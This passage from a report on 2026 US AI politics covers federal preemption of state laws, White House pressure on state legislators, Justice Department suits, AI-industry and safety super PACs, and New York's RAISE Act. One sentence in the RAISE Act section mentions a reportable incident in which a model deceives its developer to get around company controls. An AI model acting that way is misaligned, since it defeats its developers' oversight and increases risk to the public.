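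The framework also sided with the industry in its dispute with writers and artists, stating that training AI models on copyrighted material doesn't violate copyright law. It recommended that Congress stop the federal government from pressuring AI companies to change content for partisan reasons.

Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) described the four-page document as more a list of priorities than a concrete plan. Unlike in 2025, though, the White House was now asking Congress to pass national rules along with preemption. Jung, in his Washington Legal Foundation commentary, took the document as a sign that the administration had shifted its attention from the courts to Congress.

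Republicans disagreed about what those rules should be. Two days before the White House published its four-page document, Blackburn released a 291-page draft that would give developers of high-risk systems a legal duty to take care to prevent harm. It would also let state attorneys general and private citizens sue AI developers, and it would repeal Section 230, the law that protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. The White House wanted Congress to override state laws on developer liability, while Blackburn wanted a federal system of liability. Axios reported that Republicans would struggle to fit everything the White House wanted into one bill that could also win Democratic votes.

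### Pressure on Republican states

The administration also pressed Republican state legislators directly, and the best-documented case is in Utah. Fiefia, a first-term representative who had worked at Google, introduced HB 286 early in 2026. The bill covered companies that trained a model with at least 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as California's SB 53. It would have required them to publish safety and child-protection plans, given legal protection to employees who reported safety concerns, and capped penalties at $1 million. A House committee approved it unanimously.

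On 12 February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to Kirk Cullimore Jr., the Utah Senate's majority leader, that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "an unfixable bill", according to The Next Web. White House officials also spoke to Fiefia several times over two weeks and urged him not to proceed, but offered no changes that would have made the bill acceptable to them. The bill then died in the Senate. Part of it dealt with child protection, which the executive order had exempted from preemption two months earlier.

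The letter proves that the White House tried to stop HB 286, and its opposition probably made the difference. The bill had unanimous support in committee but failed after the blunt letter to the state senate's majority leader. It might have failed anyway, because the state senator whom The Next Web credits with helping to kill it had his own reason to oppose it. He reportedly said that it would have driven Utah out of the AI business. Fiefia later challenged him for his seat.

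HB 286 was one of several AI bills that Utah legislators debated that year. They passed none of them before their session ended on 6 March, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026). Fiefia said he supported a federal standard but that "silencing states is not the answer".

In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis promoted proposals to stop AI systems from using people's names, images or likenesses without their consent. Another measure, HB 1395, would have required parental consent before minors could use certain chatbots and barred companies from selling personal data that could identify users. DeSantis's proposals made little progress in the Florida House, where Speaker Danny Perez said he would rather let federal regulators take the lead. By 11 March, two days before the session was due to end, HB 1395 had been stuck in committee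 for almost two months, Bloomberg Government reported.

The evidence for White House influence is weaker in Florida than in Utah. MultiState reported that the administration pressed its allies in Florida, and Perez gave the same reason for waiting as the White House. But no one has published a letter like the one to Cullimore, and Perez may simply have believed what he said. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that governors and speakers were being "cowed and intimidated". His group campaigns for AI safeguards, so he would prefer that explanation to the possibility that Republican leaders disagreed with him.

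Many Republican state legislators had already rejected the idea that states should wait for Washington. In June 2025, 260 state lawmakers, half of them Republicans, signed a letter that urged Congress to remove the moratorium from Trump's budget bill. But signing a joint letter to Congress is easier than defying the White House over a bill in your own chamber. Fiefia said it was especially important to defend states' rights while a fellow Republican was president, to show that the principle was not partisan.

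Some Republican states still passed AI laws. Indiana's governor, Mike Braun, signed a measure that stops health providers from relying on automated systems alone to process claims. A broader Texas law, enacted in 2025, requires state agencies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system on a government website, restricts the use of AI to make sexual material involving children, and bans the collection of biometric identifiers without consent. The Texas law's Republican sponsor, Giovanni Capriglione, told Bloomberg Government that he was not particularly worried about the administration's review. He thought states should legislate against specific things they "absolutely do not want" AI to do, not against what it might theoretically do. By that standard, a transparency law for frontier developers is harder to defend than a ban on a particular use, because the transparency law is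 meant to reveal risks that have not yet caused harm.

### What the task force had done by December 2026

The Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a memo dated 9 January, set up the unit the order had called for. On 9 April xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado over its AI Act, which would have prohibited "algorithmic discrimination" from 30 June. The act was the only state law Trump had named in his order. Two weeks after xAI sued, the Justice Department moved to join the case on the company's side. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) described this as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order.

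The Justice Department relied mainly on the argument that Colorado had violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, and less on interstate commerce or federal preemption. In its announcement, it objected that companies would have to prevent unintentional differences in how their products affected people of different races or sexes, and that the law exempted some discrimination intended to advance diversity. This argument is useful against laws on algorithmic bias, but it offers no obvious way to attack a transparency law like SB 53.

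On the day the department intervened, Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement, and three days later the court blocked enforcement completely. Legislators then replaced the act with a narrower law, SB 26-189, a few weeks before the original would have taken effect, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026).

Jung counts this as the task force's first victory, though the department did not immediately answer when Axios asked whether the case was part of the task force's work (*Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). The department's contribution is also hard to isolate. The lawsuit and the intervention probably increased the pressure to finish revising the act, but Colorado had already postponed it once, and people were trying to amend it before xAI sued.

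In August 2026 the department supported xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that "nudify" people by generating fake naked images of them. It filed a statement of interest, which lets the federal government give its view in someone else's case (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026). A federal judge was considering whether to block the ban (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, 2026). The filing was awkward for the White House, which had said it supported safeguards against deepfakes. Trump had signed a law against non-consensual deepfake imagery in 2025.

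By December 2026 the Justice Department was not known to have filed its own lawsuit against any state AI law. In Colorado and Minnesota it supported a company that had already sued. Jung points out that the department would have more difficulty in cases it brought alone. Neither of its two interventions concerned a law on frontier developers, such as SB 53, which had taken effect on 1 January 2026, three weeks after Trump signed the order.

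The task force has since been merged into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, which took over its staff and open cases. Attorney General Todd Blanche ordered the merger in a memo dated 13 October, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The new body focuses mainly on foreign governments, criminal organizations and fraudsters who misuse AI. It also coordinates the department's civil lawsuits about AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. It could therefore still sue states, but challenging state laws, the old task force's only purpose, is now one of several duties.

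### The delayed review and the broadband money

The other agencies were late. Commerce missed the deadline for its review, according to MultiState, and Jung wrote on 22 June that the review had still not appeared. The Next Web reported in April that Commerce had published the review on time and had singled out laws in Colorado, California and New York. That report appears to be wrong, because Axios reported five days later that the department had neither completed nor announced the review. The delay also held up the Federal Communications Commission, which could not begin work on a national disclosure standard until Commerce had finished.

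The FTC released a proposed policy statement on 1 July, almost four months late. The FTC (2026) argued that Colorado's original act appeared to coerce companies into altering what their models produce to suit the state's ideology, and that federal law impliedly preempts such an act where the two conflict. Colorado had already repealed the act. Its replacement uses existing federal and state civil rights laws to judge whether an AI system is biased, according to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*. Arnold & Porter warned businesses that the FTC's reasoning might threaten even this narrower law. Miller and Whitford (2026) report in *US FTC proposal to preempt state AI laws raises First Amendment concerns* that some supporters of preemption also said the proposal raised free-speech problems or might not work in practice.

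The funding threat was potentially much more powerful than the lawsuits. By August 2026 Commerce had approved every state's broadband plan and expected $21 billion of the program's $42.45 billion to be left over. Its National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) had promised rules for that money by the end of the summer. Those rules would also have to list the states that were ineligible for it because of "onerous" AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026).

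On 3 September the agency allowed states to spend some of the money on connecting more homes and postponed its decision on other uses. The next day, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (Neenan, 2026) reported that states should not expect further rules soon. At the end of the month, a bipartisan group of six senators, led by Jeanne Shaheen of New Hampshire and Susan Collins of Maine, pressed Commerce to issue those rules (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*). New Hampshire alone had almost $200 million waiting. In late November, Nebraska had received about $57 million of the $405 million it was first awarded and did not know whether it would get the rest (Bamer, *Feds offer new agreement framework for states working with satellite providers*).

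These delays do not show that the administration punished any state for its AI laws. The missing rules affected states in general, and part of the money was left over because the administration had cut the cost of building networks. The administration had also published no list of offending states from which to withhold money.

The threat still seems to have worked at least once. MultiState reported that Virginia lawmakers held back on AI legislation in 2026 partly because they feared losing broadband money. The missing list may have helped the administration, because legislators considering a new AI bill could not tell whether Commerce would call it onerous. But lawmakers in 27 states filed 78 bills on chatbot safety in the first two months of 2026, and MultiState found that state AI legislation was still increasing despite the federal opposition.

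## The rival political funds and who pays for them

Leading the Future started work in August 2025, several weeks after the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws. Its founders modeled it on Fairshake, the super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections. AI safety advocates responded late that year with a rival network, Public First. These two networks have since supplied most of the election money spent on AI policy.

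### The Fairshake model

Fairshake and its affiliates put $133 million into congressional races in 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*. Their method starts with raising so much money that politicians worry about the fund before it has spent anything. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation said members of both parties were "scared they're going to replicate that model" for AI. One arm of the network supports Democrats and another supports Republicans, so the industry has allies in Congress whichever party wins.

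The advertisements seldom mention the industry that pays for them. Leading the Future's Republican arm praised Chris Gober, a House candidate in Texas, as a "MAGA warrior" who would lower everyday costs. His campaign website listed American dominance in AI among his priorities, but the advertisements focused on issues Texas Republicans already cared about.

The network also attacks one opponent to deter others. Fairshake spent $10 million attacking Katie Porter, a progressive Democrat, in California's 2024 Senate primary, and she lost. Few politicians can raise enough to answer an attack of that size, so others had good reason to avoid becoming the next target. Leading the Future used the same tactic against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI safety law.

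Fairshake backed the winner in 52 of the 61 races where it spent at least $100,000. That record is weaker evidence of its money's influence than it seems, because a committee that supports candidates who are already ahead will nearly always back winners. Leading the Future supported two Trump-endorsed Republicans in Texas who won their primaries in March 2026 without a run-off, and Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* concluded that neither race had ever been close. Such spending probably doesn't change who wins, but it can earn the goodwill of people who will soon vote on AI bills.

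The model may also work less well for AI than it did for crypto. Weigel (2025) pointed out in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that only a small minority of Americans own cryptocurrency. Most voters therefore had no strong feelings about Fairshake's cause. Many more people worry about AI, so a candidate can more easily use the industry's attacks to win votes.

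### Leading the Future

Zac Moffatt, a Republican digital strategist, and Josh Vlasto, a former aide to the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer, run Leading the Future. Both had held senior roles at Fairshake, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62*. Vlasto was still doing communications work for Fairshake in early 2026.

The main super PAC passes money to Think Big, which spends on races involving Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Gage also lists a committee called Building the Future. In the first quarter of 2026, the main super PAC gave $5 million each to Think Big and American Mission and $3 million to American Mission Florida, a state committee, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The main super PAC also finances Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit that runs issue ads.

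The network supports candidates of both parties, but by mid-2026 it had spent $8 million opposing Democrats and nothing opposing Republicans, according to Citation Needed, a project that tracks political spending by technology companies. Nearly all of the $8 million went toward opposing Bores.

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, are the largest donors. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reported that each had given $12.5 million by the end of 2025, and Gage puts each man's total by November 2026 at $25 million. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each in 2025. Smaller donors include the investor Ron Conway, the AI search company Perplexity and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir.

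Leading the Future has announced much more money than its federal filings show. The network said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but it reported only $50.8 million to the FEC for that year. In April 2026 it claimed more than $140 million. Citation Needed later counted $75.8 million in the filings of its three main committees, about $64 million less than the April claim.

Donations to Build American AI could explain some of the difference, since they would not appear in those filings. The network may also have counted pledges not yet paid. A group that wants to intimidate opponents benefits from announcing a large total, and nobody outside the network can check the part that went to the nonprofit.

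The network said at its launch that it would support candidates friendly to AI and oppose those it thought were holding the industry back, Fortune (2025) reported. It says it wants a "national regulatory framework" that creates jobs, protects users and helps the United States compete with China. Reporters at the news site NOTUS called that phrase a euphemism for stopping states from enforcing AI laws, according to the newsletter HR NEWS (2026). The network's early conduct supports their reading. In 2025, Leading the Future and Build American AI ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption, while their allies in Congress offered little federal regulation in return.

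Since then the network has become less hostile to state laws. By June 2026 Leading the Future had endorsed New York's RAISE Act, the law that made Bores a target, and Build American AI had endorsed an Illinois safety bill, SB 315. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* noted that Build American AI did so only after the bill had passed and OpenAI had endorsed it. Endorsing a bill that has already passed is a small concession, and the network was still paying to elect opponents of strict AI regulation.

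### Brockman's second $25 million

Leading the Future had said that the Brockmans would give $50 million, half of it in 2026. In February it told the New York Times that it expected the second $25 million in the first quarter, but the money had not arrived by the end of June. On 30 September the newspaper reported that Brockman had decided not to give it.

Brockman had decided against the second donation months earlier. In June he told OpenAI's staff on Slack that he felt terrible that the super PAC "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become a distraction, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). He said he and Anna had "no plans to donate more at this time", which leaves open a later donation.

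Employees had been complaining about the donation for some time. In a May interview, Brockman said that he didn't agree with every spending decision the group had made. Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* reported that Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, took the news as proof that "the pressure is working". Brockman's message mentions the effect on staff, so it is evidence that pressure inside OpenAI worked, but it is weaker evidence that progressive politicians changed his mind.

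The network remained well funded despite the lost donation. Its main committee had $31.5 million at the end of June, after transferring $20 million to its two party arms in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). But the network depended more on Andreessen and Horowitz, who had by then supplied about two-thirds of the money reported in its federal filings.

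### Public First and Anthropic's gifts

Former Representatives Brad Carson, a Democrat from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a Republican from Utah, founded Public First to oppose Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC. Carson, who also heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called Leading the Future "the forcing function".

They built nearly the same structure as their opponents. Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans, and a third super PAC, Public First, passes money to both. The parent organization, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4) and did not have to disclose the source of the nearly $10 million it gave to Jobs and Democracy in the second quarter of 2026.

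The nonprofit Public First Action said on 30 June that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The network's three super PACs had reported raising only $9.2 million, by Citation Needed's count, but had spent $20.8 million on independent expenditures. Money from the nonprofit probably explains most of the gap. Voters can therefore trace less of Public First's election money to its original donors than they can of Leading the Future's.

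Anthropic is the only publicly known large donor to Public First Action. Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift in February, and a second $20 million followed on 21 July, bringing its total to $40 million. Scripps News reported in September that Anthropic had provided half of the nonprofit's $80 million, but that share seems to come from dividing Anthropic's July total by the nonprofit's June total. When the nonprofit announced the $80 million, Anthropic had given only a quarter of it. Public First Action has not had to disclose who gave the other $60 million.

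Some of the super PACs' donors are public. Amodei gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC in the second quarter. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave it more than $2 million.

Reports differ on whether Anthropic's corporate money could go to campaigns. When the company made its first gift, Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) reported that the money would support candidates. Anthropic's announcement instead mentioned public education and policy, but it did not mention a ban on election spending. In July, Anthropic (2026) wrote that both gifts "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate".

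Even if Public First Action obeys that restriction, Anthropic's gifts have probably made more election advertisements possible. The gifts can pay for staff, polling and issue advertisements, which leaves more of the other donors' money for elections. Spending on public education also helps the nonprofit stay within the limit on campaigning by 501(c)(4)s, so it can spend more on candidates.

Public First Action wants developers of the most powerful models to disclose how they manage risks. It also wants export controls on AI chips and rules aimed at AI-assisted biological weapons and cyberattacks. It opposes preemption of state laws "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards", so it could accept preemption in exchange for a strong enough federal law.

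In July the nonprofit announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*. It needed such a project because by mid-2026 three-quarters of the network's independent expenditures had supported Democrats, while Republicans controlled both houses of Congress and the White House.

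Two allied committees spend alongside Public First. Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, is behind You Can Push Back. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street fund Dream NYC, which supported Bores.

### Meta, the White House's allies and the populists

Meta has concentrated on state elections. It put $45 million into the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million into a California committee that two of its executives run. Its money supported candidates of both parties, particularly in states that were considering AI laws or bans on new data centers.

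The company took back $25 million of the $65 million in July and August 2026, according to New York Times reporting cited in The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026). A spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments" and would not explain them. They came shortly before the general election, when a company that believed its spending was effective would more likely have spent the money.

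Trump's allies set up their own group, Innovation Council Action, because Leading the Future also supports Democrats, which had annoyed the White House. Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, runs the group, a 501(c)(4) that announced a $100 million budget in March 2026. David Sacks, Trump's technology adviser, endorsed it. The group planned to score members of Congress on their support for the president's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to back.

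Nearly three months later, Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* found no record of election spending by the group. In April, an officer had filed papers to dissolve the group and withdrawn them 11 minutes later. The group insisted that reports about its budget were accurate. A nonprofit can keep its accounts private for a long time, so the $100 million may exist, but no public record supports the figure.

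AI populists have less money and a different purpose. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that Democratic organizers founded in 2026, wants to make the industry's donations embarrassing for the politicians who benefit from them. It had nearly $400,000 at the end of June. Its backers include the American Federation of Teachers, the American Association of University Professors and people who work at AI companies. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, an OpenAI research engineer, gave it $200,000, according to an Inc. article reproduced by the Center for Political Accountability (2026).

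Tomorrow Together also campaigns against politicians it considers too close to the industry. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, leads it with Karthik Ganapathy. Gage classifies both groups as AI populists, though spending trackers often put them in the same "pro-safety" category as Public First.

### Is Alliance for a Better Future for or against AI rules?

Alliance for a Better Future's own statements contradict Gage, who describes it as a "pro-AI group" and lists it as an ally of Leading the Future. When the group launched in March 2026, its chief executive, Janet Kelly, said it would fight technology companies that wanted "regulatory and legal amnesty" and the removal of state protections, according to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules*. Macias (2026) reported in *New AI coalition targets Washington, Big Tech* that the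 group's launch video included testimony from parents whose children had been harmed after using chatbots.

Its members include the Heritage Foundation, the Institute for Family Studies and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, conservative groups that want restrictions on AI products, particularly to protect children.

The "pro-AI" label misdescribes the group's policy, which places it with the conservative critics of the industry who opposed the moratorium. The label may come from the group calling itself "pro-innovation", a phrase that Leading the Future also uses, and from the roughly $2 million it spent supporting three Republican Senate candidates in 2026. But a group can support Republicans and still want strict AI rules.

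### The funds compared

The totals in this table are not fully comparable, because some come from federal filings and others from the groups' own announcements.

| Fund | Money raised | Main donors | Position on preemption | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $75.8 million in filings by mid-2026; more than $140 million by its own count in April 2026 | Andreessen and Horowitz, $50 million together; the Brockmans, $25 million | Wants one federal law in place of state laws; has endorsed some state laws since mid-2026 | Citation Needed; Axios; Gage; Transformer |
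| Public First | $9.2 million for its super PACs in filings by mid-2026; more than $80 million for its nonprofit by its own count in June 2026 | Anthropic, $40 million by July 2026; most other large donors undisclosed | Opposes it unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards | Citation Needed; Axios; Anthropic; Anthropic |
| Meta's state committees | $65 million, less $25 million refunded by August 2026 | Meta | Works in state elections, for candidates who oppose strict AI rules | The Daily Beast; Center for AI Safety |
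| Innovation Council Action | $100 million announced in March 2026, unconfirmed | Undisclosed | Supports Trump's AI agenda, which includes preemption | Transformer; Axios |
| Guardrails Alliance | Nearly $400,000 in hand in June 2026 | AI company employees and two education unions | Wants strong AI safety rules; no specific position on preemption reported | Axios; Gage |
| Alliance for a Better Future | Planned in March 2026 to spend at least $10 million that year | Unclear | Opposes the loss of state protections | Axios; Macias |

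### The charges of self-interest

Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Pigman's *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (2026). Regulatory capture usually means an industry has gained control of its regulator, but the charge here is that Anthropic exaggerates the dangers of AI to obtain rules that would hold back its competitors. Other critics call Amodei a hypocrite for warning about powerful models while building them, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026).

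Anthropic replies that its concern about safety is genuine and that good regulation would mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". It says transparency rules should apply only to companies developing the most powerful models. This is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wants to crush startups, since small companies would be exempt.

That answer is weaker for large competitors. Anthropic said in 2025 that it already did most of what California's SB 53 would require, so similar rules elsewhere might cost it less than they would cost rivals that do less. The company also wants tighter controls on chip exports and on distillation attacks, in which someone trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. It presents both as national security measures, but they would also protect it from foreign competition.

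However, some of the policies Anthropic supports could hurt it badly. In July it proposed that governments eventually be able to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. Anthropic sells some of the most capable models, so a regulator with that power could block Anthropic's own releases. Its donations also risked worsening its relations with an administration that had already briefly shut down two of its models. The company stands to gain from some of the rules it supports, but a purely commercial strategy would probably not include the July proposal.

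Critics make a similar charge against Leading the Future's donors. Andreessen Horowitz has invested billions of dollars in AI companies and owns part of OpenAI, according to NDTV's *AI Firm Anthropic Donates $20 Million To Support AI Regulation Lobbying* and the Los Angeles Times. Brockman is OpenAI's president. Lighter rules would let these companies release products sooner and spend less on compliance. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, a nonpartisan watchdog, told Scripps News that the network judged candidates mainly on whether they would build data centers or deregulate AI.

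The network says its aims are jobs, consumer protection and American leadership over China. According to Attack of the Fanboy's summary of a WIRED interview, Brockman said he gave money to shape AI policy, not to help a party. The second part of that claim is hard to reconcile with the other $25 million the couple gave in 2025, which Gizmodo reports went to MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC. Before that year, Brockman's largest political donation was $5,400 to Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign. The change is easier to explain if he wanted influence with whoever was setting AI policy, which fits his account but is also what his critics accuse him of.

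OpenAI says these were personal donations. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), the company stated that it had never given to a super PAC and that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI". It also said that it did not direct Leading the Future or have any view into its operations. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, accused OpenAI of lying about its role in creating the super PAC.

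OpenAI was closer to the super PAC's creation than its statement suggests. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, advised the founders as they set up the network. Transformer reported that people in AI policy circles believe he chose Vlasto to help lead it, and neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when asked. OpenAI says Lehane has not been involved since, and he has criticized the group's tactics.

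Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, told Transformer in May 2026 that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later added that "the corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future replied that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI, and OpenAI denied that it or the Brockmans had given to Build American AI.

Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman, whose money helped finance the super PAC that funds Leamer's group. That would reconcile his messages with the denials, though it would also mean that one of the network's managers did not distinguish between the company and its president. Outsiders cannot check this explanation because Build American AI does not have to name its donors.

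The network's donors also disagree about state AI bills. OpenAI endorsed Illinois's SB 315, while another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz opposed both that bill and New York's RAISE Act. Leading the Future has since endorsed the RAISE Act, even though its largest donors come from Andreessen Horowitz.

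## New York's RAISE Act and the campaign against Alex Bores

In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, making New York the second state to regulate frontier AI developers. Two Democrats, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, had sponsored it. By December, Bores was running for Congress, and Leading the Future had made him its first major target.

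Bores has a master's degree in machine learning and used to work at the data company Palantir. He said he wrote the bill because AI companies had not kept the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. He showed the leading companies a draft months before he introduced it, and some gave detailed comments. By his account, venture capital groups in California declined to comment and later paid to fight the bill.

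### The bill the legislature passed

The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train frontier models. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, at a computing cost of over $100 million. The bill had no revenue threshold, so it could cover a startup that trained powerful models but had nothing to sell.

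The definition also covered models made by distillation (training a cheaper model with the help of a stronger one). Supporters wanted this clause so that the law would reach companies like China's DeepSeek. It might not have, because the law applied to a company that distilled a model only if its total spending met the $100 million threshold.

The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Before using or releasing a frontier model, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, put safeguards in place and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

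The RAISE Act's strictest rule barred developers from deploying a model that "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". California's SB 1047 had a similar rule, but SB 53 does not. Bores defended the rule by comparing AI companies with tobacco companies, which learned before anyone else that cigarettes cause cancer and kept selling them.

Several trade groups, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association, NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, asked Hochul to veto the bill. The AI Alliance (2025), which represents developers of open-source AI, had told legislative leaders that the bill would damage New York's position as a centre of AI innovation. The American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on digital advertisements against this and other New York bills.

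Anthropic had doubts too. Jack Clark, one of its founders, thought some of the definitions were too broad or unclear and called the bill "a real risk to smaller companies", according to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*. The claim about smaller companies is hard to reconcile with the bill's text, since its duties applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power.

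### Hochul's rewrite

A New York governor can negotiate changes to a bill after the legislature passes it, signing the original on condition that legislators pass the agreed changes, known as a chapter amendment, in their next session. In December 2025 Hochul proposed replacing the entire RAISE Act with a nearly word-for-word copy of California's SB 53. Lapowsky, in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, quoted a source who saw little difference between signing that version and vetoing the bill. Large developers would have to follow SB 53 in California anyway, so copying it would mainly let New York's attorney general punish violations as well.

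Another of Lapowsky's sources had a "gut reaction" that Leading the Future had scared the governor. The super PAC had released its first advertisement against Bores that week, more than six months before his primary, and Lapowsky suspected that the advertisement was also meant for Hochul. A spokesperson for Hochul replied that donations did not affect her decisions. The advertisement is very unlikely to have prompted the rewrite, which leaked within days of its release, but politicians had known about the super PAC's money since August.

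Supporters of the bill also raised money for Hochul, including $250,000 at a fundraiser Bores held for her campaign. The American Prospect reported suspicions that she had delayed acting on the bill to extract as much as possible from both sides.

Hochul had other reasons to copy California. Lobbyists for AI companies told her that the bill's ban on deploying risky models was vague and could stifle innovation, according to WRVO's *Gov. Kathy Hochul wants to soften New York’s AI bill* (2025). Julie Samuels, who runs the trade group Tech:NYC, argued that if New York and California had the same law, the country would have "a de facto national standard". President Trump signed his order against state AI laws eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, and she acknowledged that the order was part of her thinking. But dozens of parents urged her to sign the bill with few changes. They included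 Mary Rodee, whose teenage son died by suicide after an online extortion scam.

Hochul's proposal gave companies most of what they wanted, but it went further than at least one trade group had asked. Lapowsky's sources said that Tech:NYC had told legislators it preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's. This is some evidence that Hochul did not simply adopt the industry's demands.

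City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes how legislators first refused and then won back some of their bill. Hochul signed the original act on 19 December 2025 and the agreed amendment on 27 March 2026. The table compares the bill the legislature passed with the amended law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The last column draws on reporting by City & State, Lapowsky and WRVO.

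| | As passed, June 2025 | As amended, March 2026 | Who sought the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for frontier models | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Hochul, using California's text |
| Distilled models | Covered if computing power cost more than $5 million | No separate rule | Hochul |
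| Dangerous models | No deployment if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban | Lobbyists for AI companies, then Hochul |
| Safety plan | Publish a protocol with reasonable protections | Publish and follow a framework that explains in detail how the company handles catastrophic risk | Hochul proposed California's wording; legislators strengthened it |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Hochul proposed 15 days; legislators restored 72 hours |
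| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Hochul proposed a cap of $1 million; the higher fine for repeat violations came later |
| Oversight | Attorney general and the state's homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general sues | Legislators |
| Effective date | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 | Not reported |

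The 72-hour deadline matters less than it seems because the amended law counts fewer events as incidents. Under the bill as passed, a developer would have had to report the theft of a model's weights if the theft clearly raised the risk of critical harm. The amended law, like SB 53, requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury. The one kind of incident developers must report before anyone is hurt is a model deceiving its developer to get around the company's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it is exempt.

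Gounardes called the result "the strongest law in the country". It has a shorter deadline than California's law and higher fines for repeat violations. Large developers must also register with the new office, disclose their main owners and pay the office's costs. The office can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements. This may be the legislators' most valuable gain, because the law could become stricter without another vote. Unlike California's law, however, the act does not protect employees who report dangers.

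New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 are similar enough that a company can comply with both without much extra work. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) concluded that New York had harmonized its rules with California's instead of adding to a patchwork of state laws, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) also found that the amended act closely follows SB 53. By June 2026 even Leading the Future had endorsed the act, though it was still spending millions to defeat Alex Bores, who wrote it.

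### Why Leading the Future chose Bores

In October 2025 Bores entered the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, where Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring. The district covers Manhattan from 14th Street to the top of Central Park and has the highest income per person of any in the country. It is so Democratic that the primary winner was almost certain to win the seat.

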